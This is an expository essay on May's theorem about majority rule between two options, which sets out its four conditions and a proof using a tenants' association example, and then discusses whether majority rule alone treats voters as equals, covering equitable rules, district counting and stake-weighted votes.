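# May's theorem and whether majority rule is the only rule that treats voters as equals

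## The theorem and the claim that rests on it

May's theorem is a result in social choice theory, the formal study of how groups turn their members' views into one decision. It concerns a group choosing between two options, which is the simplest case. Suppose the nine members of a tenants' association can afford either a new roof or a new boiler, but not both, and five vote for the roof and four for the boiler. Nearly everyone would expect the roof to win. Yet four people must now pay for something they voted against, and they could fairly ask why the majority is entitled to decide for the whole group.

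One reason to let the larger side win is that this satisfies more people, which is a good reason if everyone cares about the matter about equally. Another, from the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, is that if the question has a right answer and each voter is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, the larger side is more likely to have found it. Both reasons depend on facts about the voters that the group may not know. May's theorem is part of an argument that needs no such facts, because it starts from features that a fair rule ought to have whatever the voters are like. Kenneth May proved that, with two options, only simple majority rule combines four such features.

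### May's paper

Kenneth Ownsworth May (1915–1977) was an American mathematician, best known, according to MacTutor's *Kenneth Ownsworth May*, for founding the journal *Historia Mathematica*. He studied at Berkeley, joined the Communist Party there, and lost his teaching post over his politics in 1940. After war service he completed a doctorate in 1946, with a thesis on the mathematical theory of employment, and went to teach at Carleton College in Minnesota. In 1948 he published a paper on the probabilities of certain election results. May (1952) presented the theorem in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, a five-page paper in the economics journal *Econometrica*.

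Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered social choice theory in the eighteenth century, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, it took off only in the twentieth, with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. In 1951 Arrow, an economist, proved that no procedure for ranking three or more options can meet a handful of conditions that each look modest. The encyclopedia's *Arrow's Theorem* lists among these conditions that the procedure respect unanimous preferences and that no single person's preferences always prevail. It was easy to take this result as bad news about voting in general.

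Like Arrow, May laid down conditions that look modest, but he found that majority rule, which most groups already used, meets them and is the only rule that does. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2006) describes the theorem as a powerful positive result in a field full of negative ones. It did not overturn Arrow's theorem, because it covers only choices between two options and Arrow's difficulty arises only with three or more.

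### Votes, profiles and rules

May allowed each voter to prefer one option, prefer the other, or be indifferent, which in a real vote usually means abstaining. A *profile* is a list of votes with one entry per voter. "Ana for the roof, Ben for the boiler, Carla abstains" is a profile for a group of three.

A *decision rule* is a function that takes everyone's votes and returns a group outcome, here the roof, the boiler or a tie. It must return an outcome for every possible profile, and nine voters can produce 3⁹, or 19,683, of them. There are far more possible rules than profiles. Even three voters can produce 27 profiles, and since each can have any of three outcomes, there are 3²⁷ possible rules, about 7.6 trillion. Most of them are silly. For example, one always returns the roof, whatever the votes, and another returns the option with fewer votes.

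*Simple majority rule* is the rule under which the option with more votes wins and equal votes give a tie. The size of the group does not matter. If three tenants vote for the roof, two for the boiler and four abstain, the roof wins. Some associations instead require an absolute majority, meaning more than half of all members, and three votes would then not be enough. May's theorem does not defend absolute majority rule, which fails one of his conditions.

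### The four conditions

*Kenneth O. May*, Hansen's (2009) lecture slides on the paper, gives four rules the tenants can try, each of which breaks a different condition and keeps the other three.

A rule is *decisive*, in May's sense, if it returns exactly one result for every profile, counting a tie as a result. A rule that adopts both options when the votes are equal is not decisive. Under that rule, with four votes for each option and one abstention, the association would have ordered both a roof and a boiler, though it had money for only one.

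May's term "decisive" is misleading because his condition permits ties, and majority rule, which meets it, produces them. In ordinary English a tied vote is indecisive, and some later writers use "decisive" for rules that break ties. Goodin and List avoid the word. Their definition of a voting procedure already requires a single result, and they call the remaining requirement "universal domain", meaning that the procedure accepts every possible profile.

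*Anonymity* means that the outcome stays the same when voters exchange ballots. If Ana and Ben had each handed in the other's paper, the count would still be five to four. A rule that counts the chair's vote twice breaks the condition. With the chair on the boiler side, five to four becomes five to five, a tie; if the chair swaps ballots with someone on the roof side, the roof wins by six to four. The ballots in the box are the same in both cases, and only their owners have changed. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, remark that anonymity sometimes goes by the name of the "one person–one vote" principle, and Hansen's word for it is "egalitarian". Those names suggest a whole ideal of equality. The condition itself covers nothing but the exchange of ballots. (The same paper is a good example of the trap about decisiveness: Dasgupta and Maskin include "(generic)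 decisiveness" among five axioms in what they offer as an alternative to May's characterization, and nobody should read May's definition into theirs without checking.)

*Neutrality* is the matching condition for options. It requires that when the options swap places on every ballot, they also swap places in the outcome. Suppose the association's rules favour boilers, so that a roof wins only with more than twice as many votes. If the roof gets five votes and the boiler four, the boiler wins. If every voter switches sides, the boiler gets five votes and the roof four, and the boiler still wins, whereas under a neutral rule the outcome would have changed.

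*Positive responsiveness* means that if an option is winning or tied and a voter moves towards it, it wins outright. A voter can move towards an option by going from opposition to abstention or from abstention to support. Hansen's slides use unanimity as an example of a rule that violates this condition. Under unanimity, an option wins if everybody votes for it, and any other result is a tie. Five to four and eight to one are both ties, so three tenants could switch from the boiler to the roof without changing the result. A rule that requires an absolute majority and otherwise declares a tie also violates the condition. If three tenants vote for each option and three abstain, the result is a tie, and it remains a tie if one of the abstainers votes for the roof.

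Both rules satisfy *monotonicity*, which means that extra support never makes a winning option lose. May's condition is stronger because it also requires that a single vote be enough to break any tie, and the theorem does not hold without that requirement.

### What the theorem establishes, and what people take from it

May's theorem states that a decision rule between two options is decisive, anonymous, neutral and positively responsive if and only if it is simple majority rule. It is easy to check that majority rule meets these conditions. The proof that no other rule does uses neutrality to show that equal votes must produce a tie, and then positive responsiveness to determine the result in every other case. The word "independent" in May's title means that none of the conditions follows from the other three, as the four rules just described show.

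Many readers conclude from May's theorem that majority rule is the only rule that treats voters as equals. This is a moral claim, and it could be false even though the theorem is true. It relies on the idea of *political equality*, which means that each member has an equal share, or an equal chance, of influence over group decisions. Political equality is not one of the theorem's four conditions. The closest condition is anonymity, which many other rules also satisfy.

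A count for three voters shows the gap between the theorem and the claim. If a rule is anonymous, its outcome can depend only on how many people vote each way, and three voters can divide in ten ways between roof, boiler and abstention. That leaves 3¹⁰, or 59,049, of the original 7.6 trillion rules, so the condition about voters eliminates nearly all of them but still leaves majority rule with 59,048 rivals. Neutrality requires a tie whenever the sides are equal and links the outcome of each remaining division to that of its mirror image, which reduces the number to 81. Positive responsiveness eliminates the other 80, leaving only majority rule.

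Many of the rival rules are absurd. For example, a rule under which the roof wins however people vote is anonymous, because it ignores all votes equally. A defender of the moral claim can reasonably reply that equal treatment requires more than anonymity, and that voters with no influence do not have equal influence in any sense worth wanting. But the defender then has to explain what else equal treatment requires, and show either that it includes neutrality and positive responsiveness or that there is another good reason to accept them.

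The rule that favours boilers is a harder case. It is anonymous, so each tenant's ballot counts as much as any other tenant's would in the same position, but the roof wins only if its supporters outnumber the boiler's by more than two to one. If this is unfair to the people who want a roof, neutrality is part of political equality, which supports the moral claim. If it is only a bias between the two options, a group could adopt the rule for some sensible reason and still treat its members as equals.

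May is careful on this point in his own summary, which Hansen quotes. He wrote that a rule not based on majority decision will fail to give a definite result in some situation, favour one individual over another, favour one option over the other, or fail to respond positively to preferences. A rule can therefore have one of the other faults without favouring any individual. May framed the summary for any number of options, a step that Arrow disputed.

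The encyclopedia article *Majority Rule* also presents critics who argue that bare majority rule does not honour equality, because it gives the minority no weight when a proportionate weight is due. The four tenants who wanted a boiler, for example, get no part of it. This objection counts against majority rule if equality concerns a voter's share of the outcome, but the definition of political equality used here concerns a voter's influence on the decision. Even on that definition, majority rule has a competitor. A group could let everyone vote and then draw one ballot at random to decide, which would give each member the same chance of settling the matter. May's theorem does not rank this procedure against majority rule, because it covers only rules that always give the same outcome for a given profile.

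### Who has relied on the theorem

Writers soon began to describe the result in political terms. Murakami (1966), in *Formal Structure of Majority Decision*, credited May with conditions for "simple majority decision or, in other words, for direct democracy". The theorem also became standard in social choice theory. Goodin and List find it near the start of the classic surveys, from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957) to Mueller's *Public Choice III* (2003). Barry and Hardin called it "a minor classic", and Goodin and List suggest that it is minor only because the proof is fairly simple.

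Theorists of democracy rate the theorem more highly. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl made it the second of his four justifications for majority rule. Bruce Ackerman introduced it early in his defence of liberal democracy in *Social Justice and the Liberal State* (1980). Goodin and List call it a key element of Charles Beitz's and Thomas Christiano's conceptions of political equality, and they also cite Coleman and Ferejohn, Martin, Risse, Saward and Waldron. Their paper extends the theorem, so they had a motive to stress its importance, but they give page references for nearly everyone they name.

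Some of the works on this list cite May's theorem without endorsing the claim that majority rule alone treats voters as equals. William Riker discussed the theorem near the start of *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) because he wanted to neutralize it before arguing against populist ideas of democracy. Dahl offered it as one of four justifications for majority rule, which is a weaker position than that claim. The list does show that people on both sides of arguments about democracy think they have to deal with May. Goodin and List add that writers in this literature only occasionally mention the theorem's restriction to two options, and that hardly any of them pursue it.

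### What to check, and in what order

Someone who must choose a rule for a group, or judge the moral claim, should first ask whether any voter has a good claim to more say than the rest. Goodin and List defend May's conditions only for regular electoral decisions, and they allow that some may need relaxing where there is a legitimate difference between voters, as on certain expert panels. The next question is whether the rule should treat the options alike. A jury does not treat conviction and acquittal alike, and some referendums deliberately favour the status quo.

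May's framework permits a tie, which would leave tenants with a leaking roof without a decision, and it excludes the use of chance. Its ballots also don't record how much a voter cares, so a tenant with water coming through the ceiling counts the same as one with a mild preference for new boilers. If May's conditions are still appropriate for the group given all this, majority rule is the right rule for it. But the claim that only majority rule treats voters as equals follows only if equality requires those conditions, and not if they are justified for some other reason, such as convenience.

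The number of options comes last, and it is easy to get wrong because a choice between two options can start out with more. The tenants' list may once have included a lift and solar panels. If so, whoever cut it down to the roof and the boiler made part of the decision before anyone voted.

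## Proving that only majority rule meets the conditions

The proof requires only counting and minus signs. It uses May's coding, in which a vote for the roof is 1, a vote for the boiler is −1 and an abstention is 0. The outcome uses the same numbers, with 0 for a tie. This coding is useful because putting a minus sign in front of a vote switches it to the other side, while an abstention stays the same, since −0 is 0.

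With n voters, a profile is a list (D₁, …, Dₙ), where Dᵢ is voter i's ballot. Let f be the decision rule, and let N(1), N(0) and N(−1) be the numbers of ballots equal to 1, 0 and −1. Simple majority rule returns 1 if N(1) > N(−1), 0 if N(1) = N(−1), and −1 if N(1) < N(−1).

### The conditions as formulas

A rule is decisive if f has exactly one value, which must be 1, 0 or −1, for each of the 3ⁿ possible profiles.

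A voting rule f is anonymous if f(D₁, …, Dₙ) = f(E₁, …, Eₙ) whenever E₁, …, Eₙ are the same ballots as D₁, …, Dₙ in a different order.

A rule f is neutral if f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ), which means that if every voter switches sides, the outcome reverses.

Suppose f(D₁, …, Dᵢ, …, Dₙ) is 0 or 1, so the roof is tied or winning, and voter i changes from Dᵢ to a higher number Dᵢ′ while nobody else changes. The rule f is positively responsive if f(D₁, …, Dᵢ′, …, Dₙ) = 1 for every voter i and every such change. This condition covers only moves towards the roof. If the rule is neutral, the same holds for moves towards the boiler, because we can reverse all the ballots, apply the condition and reverse them back. If the rule is not neutral, we have to check both directions.

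Majority rule meets all four conditions. It always gives exactly one result. Reordering the ballots does not change the counts, and reversing every vote swaps N(1) and N(−1), which reverses the outcome. A voter who changes their vote in the roof's favour increases N(1) − N(−1) by one or two, so if the roof was tied or ahead, it is now ahead.

### The proof

Let f be any rule that meets the four conditions. We will show that f agrees with majority rule on every profile.

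The first step uses anonymity to show that the outcome depends only on the numbers of votes for the roof, votes for the boiler and abstentions. If two profiles match in all three counts, one is a reordering of the other, so f must return the same outcome for both.

Next, suppose the sides are equal and f returns 1. If every ballot is reversed, the outcome must be −1 by neutrality. But the reversal leaves the number of votes on each side unchanged, so the outcome must still be 1 by anonymity. A decisive rule cannot return both, so f cannot return 1 when the sides are equal. The same argument rules out −1, so the outcome must be a tie.

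Positive responsiveness ensures that the roof wins whenever it leads. The proof is by induction on the size of the lead. Suppose the roof leads by one vote, and let one of its supporters abstain instead. The sides are now equal, so the outcome is a tie. When that supporter votes for the roof again, positive responsiveness makes the roof win outright. Now suppose the roof leads by two. If one supporter abstains, the lead is one, and the roof wins by the previous step. When the supporter returns, the roof still wins, again by positive responsiveness. The same argument extends the result to every larger lead, up to unanimity.

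If the boiler leads, reversing every ballot puts the roof ahead, so the roof wins. By neutrality, the boiler then wins in the original profile. That covers every case, and f agrees with majority rule in each.

### Five tenants

Suppose only five tenants turn up. Ana and Dan vote for the roof, Ben and Eve vote for the boiler, and Carla abstains. The profile, in alphabetical order, is (1, −1, 0, 1, −1). It is one of 243 possible profiles, 30 of which have two votes for each option and one abstention. Anonymity requires all 30 to have the same outcome.

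The result here must be a tie. If the roof won, neutrality would require the boiler to win once every voter switched sides, which changes the profile to (−1, 1, 0, −1, 1). But that profile is also one of the 30, so the roof would have to win there too.

If Carla then votes for the roof, positive responsiveness gives the roof a win by three to two. If Ben then abstains instead of voting for the boiler, the roof still wins, now by three to one. If Carla had voted for the boiler instead, the boiler would have won by three to two, because reversing every vote in a three-to-two win for the roof gives a three-to-two win for the boiler.

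Five voters can produce 21 counts. The sides are equal in three of them, the roof leads in nine, and the boiler leads in the other nine. Neutrality requires a tie in the three equal counts. Positive responsiveness then requires the roof to win the nine in which it leads, and by neutrality the boiler must win the nine in which it leads.

### A weaker condition is enough

The induction depends on abstention, since it reaches a level vote by having one supporter abstain. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) shows that the theorem still holds under a weaker condition. This condition requires a rule to respond when a voter switches all the way from one option to the other, but not when someone starts or stops abstaining.

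May's induction doesn't work under this condition. A switch changes the lead by two, so a lead of one becomes a deficit of one without passing through a tie. Holliday and Pacuit argue by contradiction instead. Suppose the roof leads by three to two, but the boiler wins or ties. By neutrality and anonymity, the roof must then win or tie whenever the boiler leads by three to two. Now let one roof supporter in the original profile switch to the boiler. The boiler was already winning or tied, so it must now win outright. But the boiler now leads by three to two, so the roof must win or tie, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for larger leads, with more switches.

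A critic who thinks May demands too much on behalf of abstainers cannot avoid the theorem by dropping that part of the condition, because the other conditions imply that part.

A computer program called Isabelle has also verified the argument, checking each logical step more strictly than human readers can. The version it checked, in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory May*, follows a generalisation by Amartya Sen in which voters rank a whole list of options.

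### From 256 rules to one

The proof shows that no other rule meets the conditions, but it doesn't describe the rules it excludes. With three voters who may abstain, there are trillions of possible rules, too many to inspect. If each voter must choose a side and the rule must always pick a winner, there are few enough to check.

Three voters can then produce only eight profiles. A rule assigns one of two winners to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules. Under an anonymous rule, the winner depends only on how many votes the roof gets, from zero to three, which leaves 2⁴, or 16, rules. Neutrality requires the winner with three roof votes to be the opposite of the winner with none, and the winner with two to be the opposite of the winner with one. That leaves two free choices and therefore four rules.

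| Rule | 3 roof votes | 2 roof votes | 1 roof vote | 0 roof votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | roof | roof | boiler | boiler |
| Minority | boiler | boiler | roof | roof |
| Odd number | roof | boiler | roof | boiler |
| Even number | boiler | roof | boiler | roof |

Only majority rule is also monotonic. Under the minority rule, the roof wins with one vote and loses if it gains a second. The same happens under the odd-number rule, where the option with an odd number of votes wins. Under the even-number rule, the roof wins with two votes and loses with all three.

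The odd-number rule seems absurd, and Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, mentions a rule of this kind as an example of what responsiveness conditions are meant to exclude. But it is a problem for anyone who equates fairness with equal influence. Like a switch on a light that has three, each tenant's vote can always reverse the result, however the other two have voted. All three tenants have this power equally, and they have more of it than under majority rule, where a tenant's vote changes the result only if the other two disagree. But they can't use it to get what they want without knowing how the others have voted, since a vote for the roof is as likely to defeat it as to help it. Anyone who wants political equality to exclude this rule has to require that a vote for an option count in its favor, and that is a requirement about responsiveness as well as equality.

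Monotonicity was enough here because there were no ties to break, although May needed the stronger condition. Grossi proves the same result for any odd number of voters. With an even number, no anonymous and neutral rule can always pick a winner, because a tied vote has the same counts after every voter switches sides. Once ties are possible, monotonicity alone also allows quota rules, which require a fixed number of votes for an option to win.

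### Why no condition is redundant

Each of the four rules the tenants have already tried fails one condition and meets the other three, so the theorem needs all four conditions. Hansen's slides give a formula for each rule. The tied vote among the five tenants, with Carla abstaining, is enough to show that each rule fails a condition.

The rule that adopts both options in a tie returns 1 when N(1) ≥ N(−1) and −1 when N(1) ≤ N(−1). With two votes on each side, both inequalities hold, so the rule returns two results and is not decisive. It still treats voters alike and options alike, and one more vote for either option would make that option the sole winner. The proof needs decisiveness because, if a rule can return both options at once, reversing evenly split ballots gives the same pair again, and the contradiction that forced a tie does not arise.

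If Ana is the chair and her vote counts twice, the outcome depends on the sign of D₁ + N(1) − N(−1), where D₁ is her ballot. She voted for the roof, so the total is 1 and the roof wins. If she exchanges ballots with Ben, the total is −1 and the boiler wins, which breaks anonymity. Reversing every ballot reverses the sign of the total, so the rule is neutral. Any move towards the roof raises the total, so the rule is also positively responsive.

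Under the two-thirds rule, the outcome depends on the sign of N(1) − 2N(−1), so the roof needs more than two-thirds of the votes cast to win. If each option gets two votes, the total is −2 and the boiler wins. If everyone then switches sides, the total is still −2 and the boiler wins again, although neutrality requires the roof to win. The rule is anonymous because it uses only the counts. As before, a voter's move towards either option shifts the total in its favour.

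The unanimity rule returns 1 if N(1) = n, −1 if N(−1) = n, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, the five tenants are tied and remain tied after Carla votes for the roof. This violates positive responsiveness, but the rule meets the other three conditions. Each of these examples also works with two voters. With only one voter, no rule can violate anonymity, because there is nobody to exchange ballots with.

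### What the 1953 note added

In January 1953 *Econometrica* published a two-page follow-up by May, *A Note on the Complete Independence of the Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (Econometric Society, 1953). *Notions of Independence*, by Bandeira, Cerioli and Viana, explains that conditions are independent in the ordinary sense if each can fail while all the others hold. They are completely independent, in a sense that the mathematician E. H. Moore introduced in 1910, if any selection of them can fail while the rest hold.

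An example adapted from Bandeira and colleagues shows the difference with three statements: it is raining; it is windy; it is cold and either raining or windy. The statements are independent because each can be false while the other two are true. They are not completely independent, because if the first two are both false, the third must be false as well.

Each of the four conditions can be kept or broken, which gives 16 combinations. Majority rule keeps all four and each of the four counterexamples breaks exactly one, which leaves 11 combinations in which two or more conditions fail. Examples of these are easy to find. The following eight rules are all decisive, and together they cover every combination of the other three conditions.

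| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Positive responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority rule | kept | kept | kept |
| Ana's vote counts twice | broken | kept | kept |
| The roof needs more than two-thirds | kept | broken | kept |
| Unanimity, otherwise a tie | kept | kept | broken |
| Ana's vote counts twice, and the roof needs more than two-thirds | broken | broken | kept |
| Ana's ballot is the outcome | broken | kept | broken |
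| The roof wins if everyone votes for it, otherwise a tie | kept | broken | broken |
| The roof wins if Ana votes for it, otherwise a tie | broken | broken | broken |

The other eight combinations come from changing each rule so that it adopts both options wherever it now declares a tie. Each changed rule is no longer decisive, but the rest of its row stays the same.

When someone examines an actual rule, complete independence means they can't infer from the failure of one condition whether another holds, as they might if the conditions were only independent. For example, a rule that gives the chair extra weight may or may not also favour one of the options.

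### Testing a rule

The proof can also be used in reverse to find which condition any other rule for two options fails. The first step is to check that the rule always gives exactly one result, even when nobody votes. If it doesn't, it is not decisive. The second step is to look for a profile in which its result differs from that of majority rule. The results are likely to differ where the vote is tied, one option leads by a single vote, turnout is low, or a clause in the rules names a person or an option. If there is no such profile, the rule is majority rule.

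Suppose the rule differs from majority rule by picking a winner in a level vote, and then every ballot is reversed. If the winner stays the same, the rule is not neutral. If the winner changes, two profiles with the same counts have different outcomes, so the rule is not anonymous. For example, many committees let the chair break ties. If the chair favours the roof, the roof wins a level vote, but the boiler wins if everyone switches sides, so the casting vote breaks anonymity. A rule that gives every tie to the boiler breaks neutrality, because the boiler wins both times.

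Suppose instead that one option has more votes but does not win outright. Let its supporters abstain one at a time until the sides are level. If the level vote has a winner, the earlier argument of reversing the ballots applies. If the result is a tie, the supporters can return one at a time. The option starts tied and ends without a win, so the rule must violate positive responsiveness at some step.

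Suppose the nine tenants adopt a quorum, so that a vote counts only if at least five of them take part, and otherwise the result is a tie. Three vote for the roof, one votes for the boiler and five stay at home, so the roof leads but does not win. If two of the roof's supporters also stay at home, the vote is level at one each, which is a tie. If one of them then decides to vote for the roof after all, it leads by two to one, but the result is still a tie, so the rule is not positively responsive.

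The same quorum can also reward people for staying away. If four tenants vote for the roof and one for the boiler, the roof wins. If the boiler's only supporter stays at home, turnout falls to four and the result is a tie.

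## Whether every voter should count the same

Anonymity is the only one of May's conditions that compares one voter with another, so the claim that majority rule alone treats voters as equals depends heavily on it. A rule is anonymous if the tellers could still work out the winner after all the ballots were tipped into one unmarked box. If they also need to know who cast a ballot, where that person lives, how many shares she owns or what qualifications she has, exchanging two voters' ballots could change the result.

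Many familiar rules fail the test. National elections often count votes by district, companies count them by shareholding, and committees let the chair break ties. Giving someone extra votes just for being who they are would be hard to justify, but counting by district, stake and expertise each have serious defenders.

### Exchangeable ballots and equivalent roles

Suppose the nine tenants live on three floors, three to a floor. The tenants on each floor vote between the roof and the boiler by majority, and the option that wins more floors is chosen. All three tenants on the ground floor want the roof, as do two of the three on the first floor, while all three on the top floor want the boiler. The roof wins with five votes and two floors. If a roof supporter on the first floor swaps ballots with someone on the top floor, the boiler wins both of those floors two to one and is chosen, even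 though the roof still has five of the nine votes.

So the rule breaks anonymity, yet it's hard to name a tenant it favours. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2021), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, use this example, with counties instead of floors, to argue that anonymity demands more than equality does. They call a rule *equitable* if, for any two voters v and w, some rearrangement of the whole electorate puts v in w's place and leaves the result unchanged however people vote. Anonymity is stricter because it requires every rearrangement to leave the result unchanged.

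Two tenants on the same floor can swap places without affecting any result. Tenants on different floors can also swap, provided that their entire floors swap with them. This covers every pair of tenants, so the rule is equitable. A rule that counts the chair's vote twice is not equitable, because any rearrangement that puts an ordinary member in the chair's place changes some results.

Bartholdi and colleagues explain the difference between equitable and anonymous voting rules using roles, which a constitution creates before anyone knows who will fill them. Under an equitable rule, a voter choosing a role has no reason to prefer one to another, even if an adversary then assigns the other roles. Under an anonymous rule, she also has no reason to care who gets which of the other roles.

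Voters with equivalent roles have the same chance of deciding the result when everyone votes at random. If each tenant tosses a coin, a tenant's vote is decisive when votes are counted by floor only if her two neighbours disagree and the other two floors also disagree, which happens a quarter of the time. Under simple majority rule, her vote is decisive when the other eight split evenly, which happens just over 27 per cent of the time. Counting by floors therefore gives every tenant slightly less influence, but the reduction is the same for all of them. If political equality means equal influence in this sense, majority rule is not the only rule that provides it.

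### How few votes can win

A *winning coalition* is a group of voters who get their way whenever they all vote alike, however the others vote. Among nine tenants, majority rule requires a coalition of five, while the floor rule requires only four, two on each of two floors. When the tenants split five to four, the smaller side wins under the floor rule in 27 of the 126 possible arrangements.

Bartholdi and colleagues prove that no equitable rule for n voters can have a winning coalition smaller than √n. They illustrate the idea with voters seated in a circle and a rule whose result doesn't change when everyone moves the same number of seats around it. If a group of s people is a winning coalition, so is the group formed by rotating it k seats. The two groups must overlap, since otherwise they could vote for opposite options and both would have to win. Two members of the original coalition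 must therefore sit k seats apart. There are n possible rotations, including the one that moves nobody, and each requires a different ordered pair of members. A coalition of s people has only s² ordered pairs, including each person paired with herself, so s² must be at least n.

They also show that, for every size of electorate, some equitable rule comes within about a factor of two of this limit while keeping neutrality and positive responsiveness. Their proofs suggest one way to build such a rule. If 100 voters sit in a circle, one group consists of ten neighbours plus every tenth person round the rest of the circle, 19 people in all. If all 19 agree, they win, and so does any group that forms the same pattern starting from another seat. If no such group agrees, simple majority rule decides. Two of these groups can't win for opposite sides, because any ten neighbours include one of the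 other group's evenly spaced members.

For 729 voters, the smallest winning coalitions compare as follows.

| Rule | Votes that can be enough to win |
|---|---|
| Simple majority rule | 365 |
| 27 districts of 27 voters | 196 |
| Districts nested in threes, through six levels | 64 |
| The circle rule | 53 |
| Lower limit for any equitable rule | 27 |

A rule under which 53 people can defeat 676 gives the 53 no special status, since any voter could be among them and they win only if they are seated in the right pattern and all agree. A defender of majority rule could object that so few people can win, but would do better to object that the rule treats groups unequally. Two tenants on the same floor can secure that floor's decision by agreeing, while two tenants on different floors can't secure anything, so pairs of tenants are not in equivalent positions even though individuals are.

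Bartholdi and colleagues therefore consider a stronger requirement, that every ordered group of k voters can take the place of every other. For k = 2, majority rule is the only rule that meets this requirement along with neutrality and positive responsiveness for nearly all sizes of electorate. The share of exceptions among sizes up to n approaches zero as n grows. Seven voters are an exception, because they can form seven trios such that every pair of voters belongs to exactly one trio and any two trios share one member. If a unanimous trio wins, and majority rule decides when no trio is unanimous, three voters can defeat four although every pair has the same joint role. For k = 6, only majority rule meets all three conditions in any electorate of at least six voters.

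This strengthens May's theorem, since equivalence among groups of six is much weaker than anonymity in a large electorate. It also shows that equality among individuals is not enough to derive majority rule. Someone who wants to derive it from equality must also justify giving each set of six people the same standing as every other.

One argument for full anonymity is that it makes manipulation harder, which Bartholdi and colleagues regard as separate from equity. A party that knows how people vote can gain by redrawing districts, but not if all the ballots are counted together. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (2024) reports a result by Kivinen, who used a slightly different definition of equity, based on pairs of voters. He found that among rules that satisfy this definition, anonymity is equivalent to several measures of resistance to manipulation by groups.

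### When a majority of districts is a minority of voters

Wodak (2024), in *Which Majority Should Rule?*, argues that an option with most of the votes should never lose because of how its supporters are spread across districts. He claims only that if the majority should rule, it must be the majority of voters, and he doesn't argue that the majority should rule.

In his example, 55 voters live in five districts of eleven, and 37 of them support Blue. Blue wins three districts, by 11–0, 10–1 and 6–5, and loses the other two by 6–5. If the one Red voter in the second district swaps places with a Blue voter in the third, Blue wins two districts by 11–0 and loses three by 6–5. Red then wins the election with 18 votes to Blue's 37. In a large electorate, Red could win with just over a quarter of the vote.

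The political philosophers Charles Beitz and Niko Kolodny think examples like this show that anonymity is too strict, because it rules out all district systems. Wodak replies that anonymity only rules out letting district results override the total vote. A parliament could keep its districts and give extra seats to the party with the most votes. Two extra seats would give Blue four out of seven. Germany has used such surplus seats, though it needed 111 of them in 2017, and critics complained that those members were not accountable to any locality.

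The disagreement with Bartholdi and colleagues is about how to measure influence. Voters in their account have equal influence if nobody knows how anyone will vote. Wodak objects that people don't vote at random, and that a voter in a closely divided district has a better chance of changing the outcome than one in a safe district. Kolodny answers that your opportunity to influence a vote shouldn't depend on how other people use theirs. Wodak replies that voting is like dancing the rumba, which takes two people, so you have less opportunity to dance it if nobody will dance with you.

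A voter in a safe district has a real grievance, but actual influence is an awkward standard for equality. Even under majority rule, when a vote is five to four, each of the five could have reversed the result by switching sides, and none of the four could. Someone who wants equal influence therefore has to ignore at least some of what is known about how people vote, and the dispute is over how much to ignore.

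Wodak's other objections don't depend on this. One is that voters can usually be divided in more than one way. Suppose the tenants' building has three staircases, each serving one flat on every floor, and the four boiler supporters live in the left and middle flats on the first floor and the middle and right flats on the top floor. The boiler wins two floors but only one staircase, so the roof wins if the association counts by staircase. Wodak cites the 2012 American presidential election as a real case, since Barack Obama won but Mitt Romney came first in more congressional districts. Anyone who defends counting by district has to explain why one set of districts should decide the result.

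Districts of unequal size create a further difficulty. If they count equally, a vote counts for more in a small district than in a large one. New South Wales has sixteen times the population of Tasmania, yet each counts as one state in an Australian referendum. If districts count in proportion to their voters, extra votes for one side can make it lose. In the example that Red won, add ten Red voters to each of the two districts that Blue won by 11–0. Blue still wins both, by 11–10, but they now contain 42 voters and Red's three districts contain 33, so the twenty extra votes make Red lose the election. This violates monotonicity if we apply it to new voters as well as existing ones, as Wodak does.

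Some researchers try to choose voting weights that give individuals equal influence. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, ask how many votes each delegate should have when delegates represent groups of different sizes and choose from a range of options. If people's preferences are independent of their group, equal influence requires weights proportional to the square root of each group's size, so a group four times as large gets twice the votes. As opinion starts to divide along group lines, the fair weights quickly become proportional to size itself. The fair weights therefore depend on how opinion divides, which may change from one vote to the next.

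The problem of size does not arise for the three floors because they are equal, but the problem of the staircases remains. The best defence of districts is that the groups themselves have a claim to be heard, which is the usual argument for federalism. In five of Australia's 45 federal referendums, "Yes" won most of the votes but lost because it did not carry a majority of the states. Wodak accepts that federalism might justify such a result as a limit on majority rule, though not as a form of it. An association of three separate buildings could make this argument, but it suits three floors of one building poorly because they share a roof and a boiler.

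### Votes in proportion to stakes

District rules can leave individuals with equivalent roles, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, defend deliberately giving people unequal roles. They propose that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it, meaning how much the choice between the options affects her interests, not how strongly she feels about it. They argue that equal votes express equal respect when stakes are roughly equal, as in most general elections, but leave some people at the mercy of others with little to lose when stakes are very unequal.

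Suppose five tenants would be slightly better off with a new roof, while the other four have no heating and badly need a boiler. We can use made-up numbers to represent how well each person would fare.

| | With the roof | With the boiler | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five roof supporters | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Each of the four boiler supporters | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Total for all nine | 70 | 77 | |

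Simple majority rule picks the roof by five to four. If each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, the boiler wins by twelve to five, and that margin of seven equals the difference between the two options' totals. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that the option with the higher total always wins if people vote according to their interests and their weights equal their stakes. The same proof works if the totals give extra importance to gains for the worst off. With no information about how much people gain or lose, there is no limit to how much worse the winner can be for total welfare than the best option. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) show in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* that weighting votes by stakes can provide a limit.

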